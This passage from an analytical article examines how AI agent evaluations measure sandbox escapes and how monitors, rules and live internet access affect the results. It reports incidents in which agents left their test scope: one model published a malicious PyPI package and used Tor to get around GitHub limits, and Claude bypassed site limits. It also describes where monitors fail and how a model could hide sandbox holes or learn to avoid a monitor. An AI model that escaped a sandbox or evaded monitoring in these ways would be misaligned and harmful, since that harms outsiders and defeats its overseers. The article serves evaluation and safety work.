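Such opportunities may be rare, so even a very large set of replays can contain few of them. If one task in 1,000 offers a chance to escape, OpenAI's 54,218 replays contain about 54 chances. If the agent takes none of them, the true rate at which it takes such chances could still be as high as 5.4%. Dividing by all the replays would give an upper limit of about one in 18,000, but that limit would be low mainly because most of the tasks offered nothing to misuse.

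The simulator can draw on the original record as long as the new model does roughly what the old one did. When the model tries something new, such as logging in to another machine, the simulator has to invent the response. An escape attempt would nearly always be something new, so the simulation is also less realistic in the cases the test is meant to study. Past tasks also reflect what people trusted an older model to do, and people may give a more capable model more access in future.

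### What the new safeguards do to the measurement

Anthropic's August practices include several safeguards besides the network block, and each of them affects what a test measures.

Before an evaluation, Anthropic wants the model being tested to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely while it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

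Anthropic recommends doing this at length. A short round of practice runs can miss rare holes that turn up during the evaluation. If an agent finds a hole once in every 1,000 runs, 100 practice runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 5,000 evaluation runs would have a 99% chance. An agent that is trying to escape should find holes more often than one with another task, so practice runs should be more useful than this comparison suggests. But they also depend on the model's honesty, because a model that hid what it found would give evaluators a false sense of security.

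If the evaluators repair every hole, a later series of tests without escapes shows that this sandbox contained this model. It doesn't show whether the model would have escaped from a weaker sandbox. The practice runs are better evidence of that, so evaluators should publish the results of those runs along with the main score.

Evaluators also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because an impossible task can unintentionally push an agent to leave the scope of the test. Several of the agents in the 2026 incidents did so after their task became impossible or seemed to be. Checking before the run isn't always enough, because a target can become unreachable partway through, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents. A faulty prompt can also make a solvable task look impossible, so UK AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

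A solvable task measures capability more cleanly but doesn't show how the agent handles an impossible one. That behaviour also matters, because agents often encounter broken links and missing passwords in ordinary work. Evaluators can test it separately with deliberately impossible tasks, like those in Anthropic's simulated-boundary tests.

Under the practices, every prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions, and evaluators should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, unlike the earlier claim that Claude had no internet access.

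The drawback of the instruction is that the test then measures whether the agent obeys a rule, not whether it would use good judgement without one. Users will often leave out such rules, as UK AISI did. Rules about the sandbox greatly improved behaviour in Siren, so a developer who tests only with rules may see much safer behaviour than some of its customers will.

The rules can also make capability scores too low, because an obedient agent won't try a forbidden route even if it could use it. Someone who stole the weights would delete the rules. The rules may also make the agent suspect that it can reach the internet, which the old wording ruled out. Evaluators can deal with most of this by running the same sealed test with and without the rules and reporting both results. The version with rules is the only one they should consider running on a live network.

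### Runs that a monitor ends

A monitor that can end a run affects scores more than any other safeguard. Anthropic's version looks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape or unexpectedly get online. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The attempt is recorded, but nobody learns whether it would have worked or what the agent would have done next.

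Suppose two models would each solve 40 of 100 exercises if nobody interrupted them. Model A often goes out of scope, so the monitor ends 50 of its runs, and A solves 20 of the other 50. Model B never sets off the monitor and solves 40. If the evaluators count the interrupted runs as failures, A scores 20% and looks half as capable as B, even though it is just as skilled and probably more dangerous.

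Leaving out the interrupted runs would give A its true score of 40% (20 out of 50), but only because the example assumes that the monitor interrupts easy and hard exercises equally often. Agents may go out of scope more often when they are stuck, in which case the remaining runs would contain too many easy exercises and the score would be too high. Without any assumption about the interrupted runs, the evaluators can say only that A would have solved between 20% and 70%.

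Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They call those patients' records censored and use the data collected up to that point. The usual methods assume that patients who left would have fared about as well as similar patients who stayed. A monitor violates this assumption by design, because it removes the runs in which the agent behaves most unusually.

Evaluators should therefore report interrupted runs in a separate category and state which action triggered the monitor. For A, that would mean 20 solved, 30 failed and 50 cut short. Readers could then see both the uncertainty about A's skill and the clear warning about its behaviour.

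A monitor also makes propensity results harder to interpret. In Siren, the newest Claude models often reached outside their sandboxes but rarely misused what they found. If a monitor ended the run at the first step outside, researchers couldn't distinguish an agent that would look into a folder and close it from one that would take a password and use it.

Evaluators can replay an interrupted run with simulated tools to see what the model would try next, but the replay can't show whether a real system would have stopped it.

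Ending a run during training can also teach the model to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour, if the model loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid that incentive. An evaluation that doesn't feed back into training doesn't have this problem.

### How much live access adds

The one clear advantage of live access is that it can reveal behavior nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the severe misconduct that came to light in the summer, and few designers of a simulated sign-up would have foreseen Mythos 5's long search for an email address.

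After an incident, a simulation can reproduce much of the behaviour. In UK AISI's later simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in most runs, without any risk to real developers. But the designers already knew what to look for, so the exercises don't show that they would have found the problem without the incident.

Results from live tests are also harder to compare. PyPI could block the disposable address service that Mythos 5 used, which would make the test harder for the next model. The two models' scores might then differ because the internet changed rather than because one model is more capable. A simulation stays the same for every model, and evaluators can run it thousands of times.

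Live access is therefore most useful for discovering new routes and least useful for measuring rates. It is better to do a few closely watched live runs, then a large simulated series based on the results, than to connect thousands of routine runs to the internet, which creates most of the danger.

### Whether supervision stops harm in time

In 2023, overseers could check an agent's actions before they affected the outside world. The scale of current tests makes that impractical. The company Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Reviewing 5,000 runs of 500 actions each, at ten seconds per action, would take about 6,900 hours. Finishing in 72 hours would require about 96 people working around the clock.

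Alerts after the fact are cheaper but may come too late. OpenAI plans to alert its security team within 30 minutes of unusual behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, according to 杨. That would be much faster than the three days that passed in the UK case. But Mythos 5's malicious package was available on PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 machines installed it. If the installations were spread evenly over an hour, seven or eight would have happened before an alert at 30 minutes.

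The UK alert also involved some luck. The agent triggered it by using Tor, which it turned to because GitHub was restricting some of its activity. Without those restrictions, the institute's general security monitoring might not have detected anything unusual.

Blocking an action before it runs is the only form of supervision that prevents the harm entirely, and it requires an accurate monitor. Irregular explains that this is difficult in a hacking test because the legitimate actions also look like attacks, and existing tools flag most of them. The incidents were rare and usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of turns.

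Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an incident, and a monitor catches 95% of incidents but also stops 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it would stop about 100 harmless ones and one harmful one, so 99% of its alarms would be false. The evaluators could accept losing 1% of their runs, but the people who receive the alarms might stop taking them seriously, which is the greater danger. A monitor given the exact scope of each exercise, as Anthropic recommends, should do better, but the company's decision to keep its tests offline suggests that it isn't yet satisfied with the monitoring.

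### Who bears the risk

When a live test goes wrong, the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part. In the UK incident, the last barriers were two people who did not work for the institute: a volunteer who refused suspicious code and a member of the public who opened it in an isolated environment. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told 杨 that these models may already have victims nobody knows about.

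Sealing a test doesn't remove all the risk. If the test misses an ability, the people exposed to the released model bear the consequences. They didn't agree to that either, and there may be far more of them than a test with internet access would put at risk.

A developer can take on the uncertainty left by a sealed test itself. It can assume that the model is more capable than the test showed, and add safeguards or delay the release. The developer then spends more money and time. Live testing reduces that burden for the developer by exposing outsiders to the agent, and they are the ones harmed when something goes wrong.

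The October cases complicate this argument. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions during Anthropic's internal use as well as in its tests. Taking evaluations offline doesn't protect the websites that Claude visits during ordinary work, and it gives Anthropic fewer chances to observe the problem under controlled conditions.

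Responsibility is also harder to assign when a developer hires somebody else to run the test, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One of OpenAI's models also reached a real website during an Irregular test, and CTech reports that OpenAI is now reviewing how it and its evaluators set boundaries, handle credentials and decide when to stop.

Evaluators could avoid the problem in some live tests by asking permission. The student in the 2023 phishing test had consented, and a company could agree to let an agent attack a copy of its systems or try to get past its sign-up checks. Its staff would know a test might happen, which could make them more alert than usual and lower the agent's score. The permission would cover only that company, so the evaluators would still need to block the agent's network access to everyone else.
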